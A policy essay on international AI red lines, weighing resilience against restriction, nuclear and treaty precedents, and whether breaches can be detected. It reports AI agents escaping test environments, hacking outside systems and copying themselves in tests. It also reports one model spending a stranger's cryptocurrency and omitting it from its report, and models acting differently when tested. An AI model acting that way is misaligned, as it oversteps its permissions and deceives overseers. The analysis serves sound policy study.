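### Resilience instead of restriction

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation and describe its outlook. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set by how quickly people and organisations change. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. To manage the risks of AI, they want a broad set of defences, including resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it "must become central".

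In describing this outlook, the three take no position on red lines, bans or treaties. They criticise people who treat slowing the growth of AI capabilities as "the main way to keep society safe", though they accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections beyond aligning models and keeping them from people who would misuse them.

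Earlier in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had discussed restrictions more directly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people other than those who cause the harm, and bypasses normal government processes. They do not rule out such interventions, but they would demand more justification for each of these features that an intervention has.

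They do not apply this test to AI red lines, but it distinguishes some of the proposals from others. A treaty ratified by legislatures would not bypass normal government. If it banned a capability, it would still be precautionary and burden developers more than criminals. A ban on a use, such as mass surveillance, would burden the government or company that wanted to carry out the surveillance.

Critics mainly argue that red lines would be hard to enforce. Nuclear non-proliferation took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was workable because nuclear weapons depend on a material that is hard to obtain. The techniques for building AI are well known, and rivals can match the most advanced models within months. To contain a dangerous capability, a government would have to restrict models with published weights and then perhaps access to commercial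 ones. It might have to do the same for the next powerful digital technology. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions could fail all at once, leaving a society that had relied on them unprepared.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather protect the targets of attacks than restrict AI. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and these tools became a standard part of cyber defence. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the American attempt to restrict encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials eventually undid the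 restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, reaches a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that misuse of advanced AI could be catastrophic, but thinks a strict non-proliferation regime would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging". In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) of the research organisation RAND adds a reason that might appeal to Washington. He argues that a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so resilience is part of competing well.

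Restrictions and resilience can also work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals need 12 months to secure their computers against a new kind of attack, and that freely available models will be capable of that attack in 4 months. The hospitals will be exposed for 8 months. If governments can delay those models by 5 months, the exposure falls to 3 months. But if nobody pays for the hospitals' security work, the delay only postpones the attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for such short-term restrictions but oppose treating them as the main defence.

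Critics reply that these arguments assume AI will stay within certain bounds. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and end with models so capable that today's judgements about what AI cannot do will be "moot". Better-defended hospitals would be little help against a system that nobody could correct or shut down.

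Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously and have begun testing for it. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents wrote. The researchers conclude that agents cannot yet do open-ended research, although they have improved rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to verify. This is useful evidence about current agents, but it cannot settle a disagreement about the next ten years. Supporters of a red line on self-improvement want it in place before agents pass such a test.

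### AI is not a bomb

Some people who want strong limits on AI also think the nuclear comparison is misleading. The Federation of American Scientists worked on its *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The briefing book describes AI as a general-purpose technology in which private companies play a much larger part than they did in the early nuclear programmes. It also argues that AI's risks come from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure. Arms control and non-proliferation, by contrast, were designed for distinct technologies and actors.

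Another common objection, according to Hatz, is that AI has produced nothing like the international agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. This oversimplifies the history, since Tannenwald showed that revulsion at nuclear weapons came only later.

Of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, the fact that AI is software matters most for detecting violations. Several of the scholars Hatz reviews therefore propose monitoring the advanced chips used to train AI, much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium, because the chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. The comparison fails again when a developer publishes a model's weights, which, unlike uranium, can be copied. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of such models, but only at the right points in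 the chain.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it seems, at least within one country. A single letter from the Commerce Department took two of the most advanced models off the market.

AI's usefulness is a strong argument against banning capabilities, but a weaker one against banning particular uses. Chemistry is also widely useful, and private firms dominate the chemical industry, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of toxic chemicals as weapons while allowing many of the same substances for peaceful purposes.

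Hatz argues that even without a close match, the nuclear analogy gives scholars a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, makes radical proposals easier to discuss, and provides examples of what not to do. One such example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international organisation. According to one account Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

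A ban on building more capable models that began today would leave American companies with the best models still allowed, and China might see it much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. The plan failed, but the nuclear taboo still developed over the following decades, without any international body controlling the technology. Hatz also passes on a warning about any lesson drawn from nuclear history, which happened only once, so nobody can check what would have followed from different choices.

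### What each objection defeats

Washington's objection rules out an effective treaty with a central authority for as long as the United States stays out, because the treaty would not cover the leading developers. It still leaves room for other kinds of prohibition, and for an understanding between governments that no organisation administers.

The case for resilience is broader, because it applies to national bans as well as treaties. It is a strong argument against prohibiting any capability that others can soon reproduce, and against making prohibition the main defence. It has little bearing on a rule against governments handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, since they could keep that rule however widely AI spread. Whether it defeats a red line on loss of control depends on whether society could recover from losing control, but Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on restrictions is about misuse.

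The differences between AI and nuclear weapons mean that eighty years without nuclear use cannot show that an AI red line would hold, but they do not show that it would fail. They undermine only part of the comparison, and a government could have good reasons to forbid something even if nuclear weapons had never existed.

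## Can anyone tell when a red line has been crossed?

A government that accepts a red line will want to know when others break it. This is easy with nuclear weapons, because nobody can explode one in a war without the world noticing. With AI, specialists disagree about whether systems have crossed even the proposed red line that looks most similar, the one on autonomous replication. A system replicates autonomously when it copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help, and presumably a copy is either running or not. One group of researchers announced in December 2024 that AI systems had crossed this line, but other specialists were still writing in June 2026 that none could fully do it.

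### The Fudan announcement and the British tests

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai made the announcement in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, which reported tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Both models were weaker than the best commercial ones of the time, but the researchers could run them on their own machines. A commercial model depends on its developer's servers, so any copy it made would stop working once the developer switched them off.

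The researchers gave each model software that let it make plans and run commands, told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", and left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine, and neither ever refused. Some failures were clumsy, including one in which the system shut down the program it was running on. OpenAI and Google had given their own, stronger models the lowest risk rating for self-replication.

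The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a more cautious conclusion in 2025. For *RepliBench*, its set of 65 tasks in 20 families, the institute identified four abilities that an AI system would need to replicate in the real world. The system must get hold of its own weights, set up a copy on new computers, acquire the money or computing power to run it, and keep it running while people try to regain control.

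The institute tested seven frontier models on each of these abilities separately. The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 with the hardest version of each task. The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed the identity checks that financial companies carry out on new customers, and they struggled to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that no model could yet do every part of the job.

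Even the 50 per cent is more generous than it sounds, because a model had ten attempts at a task and needed only one of them to work. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 7 per cent chance on each attempt has a

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52,

or 52 per cent, chance of at least one success. Qwen's nine out of ten at Fudan were single attempts.

The two teams disagreed mainly because they set different tasks. The Fudan researchers supplied the computer and the model's files, and nobody tried to stop the copying. The British institute was considering a system that would have to escape from its developer, support itself financially and avoid recapture. Fudan's follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), adds that earlier evaluations tested parts of the task, while Fudan tested all of it. Results on the parts can make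 a model look more capable than it is at the whole task. A model with an independent 60 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the four abilities would have only a 13 per cent chance of succeeding at all of them (0.6^4 ≈ 0.13).

The British tests are useful for ruling out replication, because a model that fails at any necessary part of the task probably cannot replicate. The institute does not claim that a model that passed every part could complete the whole task. The Fudan trials show that copying was not the obstacle to replication, at least on an unguarded machine.

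Whether that crosses the red line depends on the definition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete copy "onto other machines or clusters" without human supervision. Fudan's ten recorded trials per model would not qualify because they took place on a single machine. An earlier run might qualify, since a system copied itself between two machines on a local network.

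### Higher scores, easy targets

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, although the institute saw these gains only in controlled, simplified environments.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a test of the whole task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into another computer and set up a working AI model there. The table gives the results for two families of commercial models, excluding runs in which the model refused.

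| Model | Released | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 in 36 runs | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 in 37 runs | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 in 36 runs | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 in 47 runs | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 in 85 runs | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 in 36 runs | 33% |

GPT-5.4's rate excludes 46 runs in which it refused, and counting those as failures would cut the rate sharply, to 15 per cent. An inspector would leave the refusals out when enforcing a ban on the ability, but count them when enforcing a ban on the behaviour.

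The researchers had the models in the table copy a Qwen model rather than themselves, because the developers of those models keep the weights on their own servers. Several Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, did copy themselves, and the most successful did so in 33 per cent of runs. In a separate demonstration, a single instruction led one of these Qwen models to spread to three more computers, one after another, in under three hours.

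The targets were easy, as the researchers had planted the security flaws themselves (Euronews, 2026). Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results might look much less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. A month after the Palisade test, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, still described current agents as "not yet capable of fully autonomous replication using publicly available techniques", based on the British institute's work from 2025.

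In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) estimated from another study that a self-spreading AI agent completed a full attack about 37 per cent of the time. In October, Anthropic released an AI agent on a simulated network of eight computers and instructed it to spread. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), reached all eight in four of five trials. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that stronger models could also complete the task. Smaller models managed only individual steps, but Anthropic estimated that one of them could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

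Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, replied that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. Its researchers told the programs to spread and used their own software to launch them, and the target machines required no password.

For the Beijing red line, the missing passwords matter more than Kurtzer's point about the instructions, because the line forbids being able to replicate, whether or not anyone gives the order. There are many levels of security between an unprotected test machine and a bank's computers, and an AI system may be able to copy itself at some levels but not others. Replication is therefore a matter of degree, as with most of the other red lines, and a government would have to choose a level of security before it could say that a system had crossed the line.

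No one had to act on Fudan's announcement. Air and colleagues record that OpenAI moved replication to a research category in its current safety framework, dated April 2025, so the ability no longer delays a release. In 2026, Anthropic removed its own replication threshold from the list that triggers stronger safeguards, having already demoted it before the announcement.

### "Approval and assistance" in four cases

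The Beijing line on copying and self-improvement bars an AI system from copying or improving itself, or building an equally or more capable successor, without "explicit human approval and assistance". "Assistance" can be read loosely, so that supplying the computers and files is enough, or strictly, so that people have to do some of the work themselves.

Researchers at Fudan told a model to copy itself on one machine, which is explicit approval. They prepared the machine but did nothing during the trial, so they assisted on the loose reading but not on the strict one. The signatories also did not specify whose approval counts. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said they worried more about criminals using AI agents than about AI acting alone. A criminal who sets up a self-copying program and orders it to spread has approved the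 copying and, on the loose reading, assisted it.

Suppose that the model must also obtain money and computers. Nobody assists it on either reading, so a system that can do this is over the line even if someone approved the copying. The evidence that models can do this is incomplete. Palisade's models took over computers that the researchers had made vulnerable, and did not have to pay for anything. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a partial example. An OpenAI model that had run out of funds for a coding task spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. It obtained resources without permission, but it did not use them to copy itself.

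A coding assistant that writes training code for staff does not seem to cross the red line. Employees request each piece of code, check it and start the training, which counts as both approval and assistance however those terms are interpreted.

The hardest case is a team of AI agents doing research under a standing authorisation. Suppose that in January a company's managers approve a year of experiments, which AI agents then design, run and judge on the company's computers, with no person doing any of the research. By June the agents have trained a better model. The managers explicitly approved the programme of work, but not this model, which nobody had imagined in January.

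| Case | Approval | Assistance | Over the Beijing line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to copy itself on one machine | Yes | Set-up only | Yes on the strict reading, no on the loose one |
| Must also obtain money and computers | For the copying, perhaps | None | Yes |
| Coding assistant for staff | Yes, for each task | Yes | No, judging by what it does |
| AI team under a standing authorisation | Once, in advance | Computers only | Yes on the strict reading; on the loose one, only if approval must be specific |

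The words "able to" complicate even the case of the coding assistant. The same model could write code for staff in one office and work in the autonomous team in another. If the team crosses the line, so does the model, even when it is only helping an employee. A rule about how companies use the model could treat the two offices differently. The Global Call's organisers require only authorisation in their version, so the AI team could carry on if a standing approval is enough.

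These last two cases are close to current practice. Experts at a December 2025 workshop noted that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, according to The Future Society's summary of the discussions. *Signals in the Noise* reports that in early 2026 frontier models could complete well-defined software tasks that take an expert more than four hours, and that the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling about every seven months.

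As AI agents take on longer tasks, people have fewer chances to step in. In a training project that would take experts 400 hours, a person might review the work each time an AI agent finishes a task. Four-hour tasks would allow 100 reviews, 40-hour tasks would allow ten, and a single 400-hour task would allow only one, at the end. The company would have gone from the coding assistant to the AI team without changing its rule that a person must approve every task. If governments wait to define "assistance", developers' working practices may settle the definition first.

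### Measuring self-improvement

Self-improvement is continuous, so participants in the workshop thought any threshold for it would be somewhat arbitrary, and therefore open to political and technical dispute. It is also hard to define what counts as self-improvement. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) describes agents that replaced the model they ran on without being told to. If the new model was better, the agent had improved itself without approval or help. But it had not invented anything, and a person could have made the same change by picking another model from a menu.

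Workshop participants also discussed a narrower line, a ban on systems that update their own weights while they are running. This would be much easier to verify, because an inspector could record a model's weights and later check whether they had changed. It is also close to Schelling's all-or-none limit, since the weights either change or stay the same. However, the AI team with the standing authorisation would comply with the ban, because it trains a successor without changing its own weights.

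A threshold based on the pace of research, like Anthropic's, would cover that team. But applying it requires an estimate of how fast people would have progressed without AI, which an inspector could not read directly from a machine.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The Beijing line on cyberattacks has two conditions, autonomy and serious harm, and autonomy can be hard to judge in real cases. In 2025 Anthropic reported what it called the first espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites this report as an example of "semi-autonomous" hacking, in which people manage teams of AI agents and leave them to work for a while. A government that wanted to declare a breach could stress how much the agents did, while one that did not could point to the people managing them.

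The incidents of 2026 involved more autonomy. In July the AI platform Hugging Face announced that a system of AI agents had broken into its computers and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, but the company did not know whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified itself the following week and said that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models had been trying to complete tests of their hacking skills.

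A week after OpenAI came forward, Britain's AI Security Institute had an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that staff ran 122 times, with internet access and with some safety filters switched off. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers, declared an incident and contained it within about an hour.

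In September, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public government information. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the research organisation Transluce had found OpenAI's agents probing data providers for weaknesses during routine tasks. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) lists Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico among the targets of previously undisclosed attacks. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the forensics firm Asymmetric Security then counted 55 targeted websites between March and 20 September. Most of the data the agents collected was public.

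In these cases the agents chose targets that nobody had assigned to them, so the incidents meet the condition of autonomy better than the 2025 campaign does. It is less clear that they meet the condition of serious harm, because reports mostly describe unauthorised access and copied data rather than large financial losses. If the Beijing signatories had forbidden attacks that *cause* such losses, these incidents might not count as violations.

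The red lines forbade the ability itself, and an AI system that breaks in without taking any data may still have shown that it has that ability. By that standard, OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the Critical level matters more than how much data its agents took.

Nobody had the authority to declare a breach, because no government had made the line binding. Instead, a victim, a developer, a government laboratory, a foreign government and outside researchers reported security incidents. OpenAI paused some training and, in August, published a technical report alongside reports by two independent firms. Forlini notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the company still had not disclosed everything.

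The delays would be a problem for any treaty. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the activity that Asymmetric Security traced had gone on for about six months. A rival government that learned of a breach so late, from a newspaper or from the offender, would have little reason to trust further assurances.

### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest things to inspect, since training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Participants in the December workshop wanted companies that rent out computing power to log and disclose large jobs, so that regulators could see when and where someone was training a powerful system.

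Counting chips works much less well for detecting replication. The Qwen model that copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs needed only one chip of an older type than the H100. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Anthropic's researchers also ran a small model, slowly, on 15 cheap television boxes. Inspectors might notice such a model while its developer was training it, but not once the weights were public.

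Inspectors could check records of training runs using a cryptographic commitment. Before training, the developer publishes a short code calculated from its detailed plans, and it does the same for its logs as the work proceeds. The code does not reveal the contents, but any later change to the records would produce a different code. An inspector who is later given access to the records can therefore tell whether the developer has altered them. The method cannot establish that the records were accurate or complete when the code was published, and a training run that nobody recorded leaves no code to check.

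Test results are more informative when a model succeeds than when it fails. GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 85 runs, but a model that succeeds 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 7.5 per cent chance of failing all 85 (0.97^85 ≈ 0.075). Someone who ran such a model 200 times would almost certainly get at least one working copy. Results also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.4, released four months after GPT-5.1, succeeded in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, as some did in the British institute's trials.

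A treaty might still work with imperfect tests if someone independent ran them. One idea from the workshop was for governments to set acceptable levels of risk and license private organisations to test models against them, as certifiers test electrical goods. A developer whose model failed could lose its licence to operate. This would at least give someone the authority to declare a breach. The participants expected companies to resist by claiming trade secrecy, and governments by claiming exemptions for national security. Military laboratories, whose breaches would worry a rival most, would be the first to claim those exemptions.

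### Which lines are clear enough?

The obstacles that workshop participants listed suggest that some red lines are much closer to being usable than others, although The Future Society's report on the workshop does not rank the lines or claim that the participants fully agreed.

The line on weapons of mass destruction is the best defined, because treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons already exist. Several participants preferred to apply those treaties to AI, through international courts if necessary, instead of negotiating new and possibly weaker ones. Measuring how much an AI system helps a weapon maker is a separate task. Uplift studies, which the workshop recommended for studying manipulation, would also be suitable here. In these studies, researchers compare what people achieve alone, what they achieve with AI and what the AI achieves by itself. This would supply the baseline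 missing from the Beijing wording, but governments would still have to decide how large a difference is too large.

Manipulation is harder both to define and to measure. Participants could not settle what counts as "material" manipulation, and proving that an AI system caused a particular person's psychological harm is difficult because the effects vary and often appear late. Some feared that requiring quantified evidence would prevent anyone from ever acting. A proposed ban on secret communication between AI systems is fairly easy to state, but participants described such communication as nearly impossible to detect.

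Another proposal was to keep advanced models from directly controlling the computers they run on or large financial services. Inspectors could check accounts and access permissions, which is simpler than testing what a model can do. The rule would also remove some of what a system needs to replicate in the real world. But the participants warned that a capable model might get around the restrictions or persuade a person to act for it.

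The line against letting AI launch nuclear weapons is among the simplest to state, and the participants wanted an international ban on systems that could launch them. But they expected inspectors to struggle to tell whether a human had really made the decision, because an officer might approve whatever the system recommended. Everyone would see the explosion after such a launch, but outsiders might never learn whether a person had decided on it.

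## Can a prohibition take hold before a disaster?

The nuclear taboo formed after people saw what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Supporters of AI red lines want governments to agree on prohibitions before anything comparable happens. Governments have sometimes banned things in advance, but the bans that held mostly covered things few governments wanted.

### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the best-known account of how international norms form, divides the process into three stages. During *emergence*, committed advocates try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. During the *cascade*, governments adopt the norm in quick succession, often without domestic pressure, because they care how other governments see them. During *internalisation*, people come to take the norm for granted and stop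 debating it. Few people now ask whether women should vote, for example. The experts who dismissed Schelling's example of using underground nuclear explosions to generate electricity, without feeling any need to argue against it, had internalised a norm.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Campaigners for women's suffrage needed more than 80 years, from 1848 to 1930, to persuade 20 countries, and another 48 or so followed in the next 20 years. For landmines, 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and by their count 124 had accepted the treaty by December.

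Support from many states is not enough if the norm cannot achieve its aim without certain others, which are called critical states. A state that neither makes nor uses landmines is not critical to a landmine ban. Finnemore and Sikkink call these hypotheses tentative, and they stress that many norms never reach a tipping point.

A third of the UN's 193 members is about 65 states. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines report contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but a diplomat's attendance at a workshop does not commit a government to anything. The proposed red lines on AI capabilities are therefore still at the emergence stage. They have energetic advocates backed by organisations, which Finnemore and Sikkink find in most successful campaigns. They also have some high-level sympathy. On 24 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments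 to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But baselines, with safeguards to match the risks, are closer to thresholds than to prohibitions.

Some red lines on uses of AI look more advanced. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. However, the recommendation is not binding, so adopting it committed them to little. Finnemore and Sikkink instead test for a norm by asking whether those who depart from it feel obliged to explain themselves. In the 1990s the United States kept giving reasons for its landmines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without a norm against landmines.

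AI developers explain themselves too, but they appeal to a risk threshold rather than a red line. When OpenAI released Astra, which appears to have an ability that the Beijing signatories wanted to forbid, it argued publicly that its safeguards were good enough. If it had recognised a red line, it would have had to explain why it built the model at all.

### Gas and landmines

The first ban on chemical weapons came before the gas attacks of the First World War. At a conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, although no army yet had an effective one. Germany accepted the rule, but in April 1915 its troops released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which were not projectiles. Britain responded by using gas itself within five months. The ban had failed in the first major war that tested it.

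Governments tried again in 1925 with the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans possession, took effect in 1997, 82 years after Ypres. Its parties have since destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Iraq used gas in the 1980s and Syria did so after 2013, but most armies gave up gas without losing much, since they had other weapons.

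The political scientist Richard Price argues, in Finnemore and Sikkink's summary, that chemical weapons are no worse than many others. He thinks the prohibition lasted partly because people associated them with poison, which earlier rules of war had already forbidden. The First World War supports him, because artillery killed far more soldiers than gas did and no government proposed to ban artillery. If Price is right, the failed rule of 1899 may still have been useful. It had already set gas apart, so when the attacks came, people could see them as a crime and not just as the use of a new weapon.

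Campaigners against landmines had to change people's minds about a weapon that armies had used for generations. Soldiers had condemned mines as cowardly in the nineteenth century but gradually accepted them. By the early 1990s most governments regarded mines as legal, useful and defensive. Aid workers and doctors collected figures from field hospitals and published photographs of people who had lost limbs. In 1992 several organisations founded an international campaign. A UN conference produced only weak restrictions, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere and decide by a two-thirds majority if necessary. They took 14 months to agree on a treaty that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

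The treaty nearly ended the trade in these mines and greatly reduced their use, even by some states that had not joined. Most members gave up little by joining, because they faced no invasion. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which have more reason to fear invasion because they border Russia or its ally Belarus, announced that they would leave the treaty.

### Lasers, clones and edited embryos

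The ban on blinding lasers is the clearest example of a successful ban in advance. In 1995 governments added a protocol on these weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Armed forces in about thirty countries were interested in lasers, and some types had already reached the battlefield, but no war had left large numbers of soldiers blinded by them. The International Committee of the Red Cross held four meetings of technical, medical, psychological and legal experts to persuade governments. The campaign hardly needed victims to make its case, because anyone can imagine going blind.

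The ban also required armies to give up little. The United States, which had at first opposed it, secured a text that covers only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies could keep lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling sensors, even if these sometimes blinded a person by accident. The banned weapons had little military value, and most armies found them repellent.

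Human reproductive cloning means creating a child who is a genetic copy of another person. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many governments outlawed the practice before anyone had succeeded in cloning a person. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty. Almost every government opposed cloning a child, but the United States and others insisted the treaty also prohibit cloning embryos for medical research. Britain, China and others refused to give up that research, so the negotiations failed.

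In March 2005, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration calling on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members at the time supported it. Britain voted against it even though it had already made reproductive cloning a crime.

No one has produced credible evidence of a cloned child, but the declaration probably contributed little to this. Cloning is inefficient and dangerous in animals, hardly anyone needs it to have children, and many countries already prohibited it by law. The negotiations are more instructive for AI red lines than the result. Governments that agreed on one prohibition failed to turn it into a treaty because some insisted on adding another.

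Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. Here too, rules existed before the first announced births. A European convention of 1997 forbids the practice, though neither Britain nor Germany has joined. Chinese health regulations of 2003 prohibited it in fertility treatment. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made the practice a crime.

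The rule did not prevent the breach, but it made He Jiankui an outcast instead of a pioneer. It helped that the breach was easy to recognise, because he announced it himself and two children had been born. The disputes over self-replication have shown that AI developers could cross some of the proposed lines without anyone agreeing that they had.

### Checking the campaign's precedents

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines argue that international red lines are possible, writing that "humanity has consistently come together" when the consequences of inaction were too catastrophic. They list eight precedents. Seven are treaties, all made after people had suffered or measured the harm in question. The eighth, the declaration on human cloning, came before the harm but is not legally binding. The organisers say that it "established a crucial global norm", which seems generous because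 the declaration divided the General Assembly. They do not mention blinding lasers, which would have been a better example.

The organisers are more candid about the landmine treaty and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which they present as evidence that middle powers and campaigners can create binding law "even when the largest military powers refuse to join". The United States, Russia, China and India have stayed out of the landmine treaty, and none of the nine states with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban.

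A landmine treaty can do a lot of good without the United States, because a field in Cambodia is safer once Cambodia and its neighbours stop laying mines. The nuclear ban, by contrast, has not removed any warheads from the states that own them. Like the nuclear ban, a prohibition on dangerous frontier models would achieve very little unless it covered the few countries where companies can build them.

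The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging of the eight. Scientists had predicted the damage in 1974 and found a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments acted before most people had suffered any harm. Every UN member eventually joined. But scientists had already measured the damage, only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were available or in development. The protocol also works through schedules and exemptions, so it is a better model for a managed reduction than for a taboo.

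### The campaign against killer robots

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are the closest test for AI red lines. They increasingly depend on AI, and the Global Call's organisers include them among their examples of red lines. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed these weapons since 2014.

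The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared this campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines. Both researchers support its aim, and Sauer belongs to a committee of scientists that helped put the issue on the agenda. But they concluded that the campaigners had copied a strategy that did not suit the problem.

Unlike a landmine, which is an object, autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off. A drone that picks its own targets may look exactly like one that a person is steering. Autonomy also leaves no characteristic injury, so campaigners have had nothing like the photographs of people who lost limbs to landmines. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it sounds like science fiction and makes it easier for opponents to call a ban premature.

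Rosert and Sauer also worried about the campaign's main legal argument, that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. This was a strong argument against landmines because a mine will never be able to tell the difference, but other machines might. They recommended a categorical objection instead, that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity however accurate the machine is. The argument about accuracy holds only until the technology improves, and a red line on AI that lasts "until it can be done safely" has the same weakness.

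They also suggested asking for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a class of weapons that nobody could define. Because the CCW decides by consensus, a single state can block a proposal, and they wanted supporters to press for majority votes there. They thought it was too early to take the negotiations elsewhere, because in 2020 the campaign had only about 30 states behind a ban and no government willing to lead as Canada had on landmines. By contrast, the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*.

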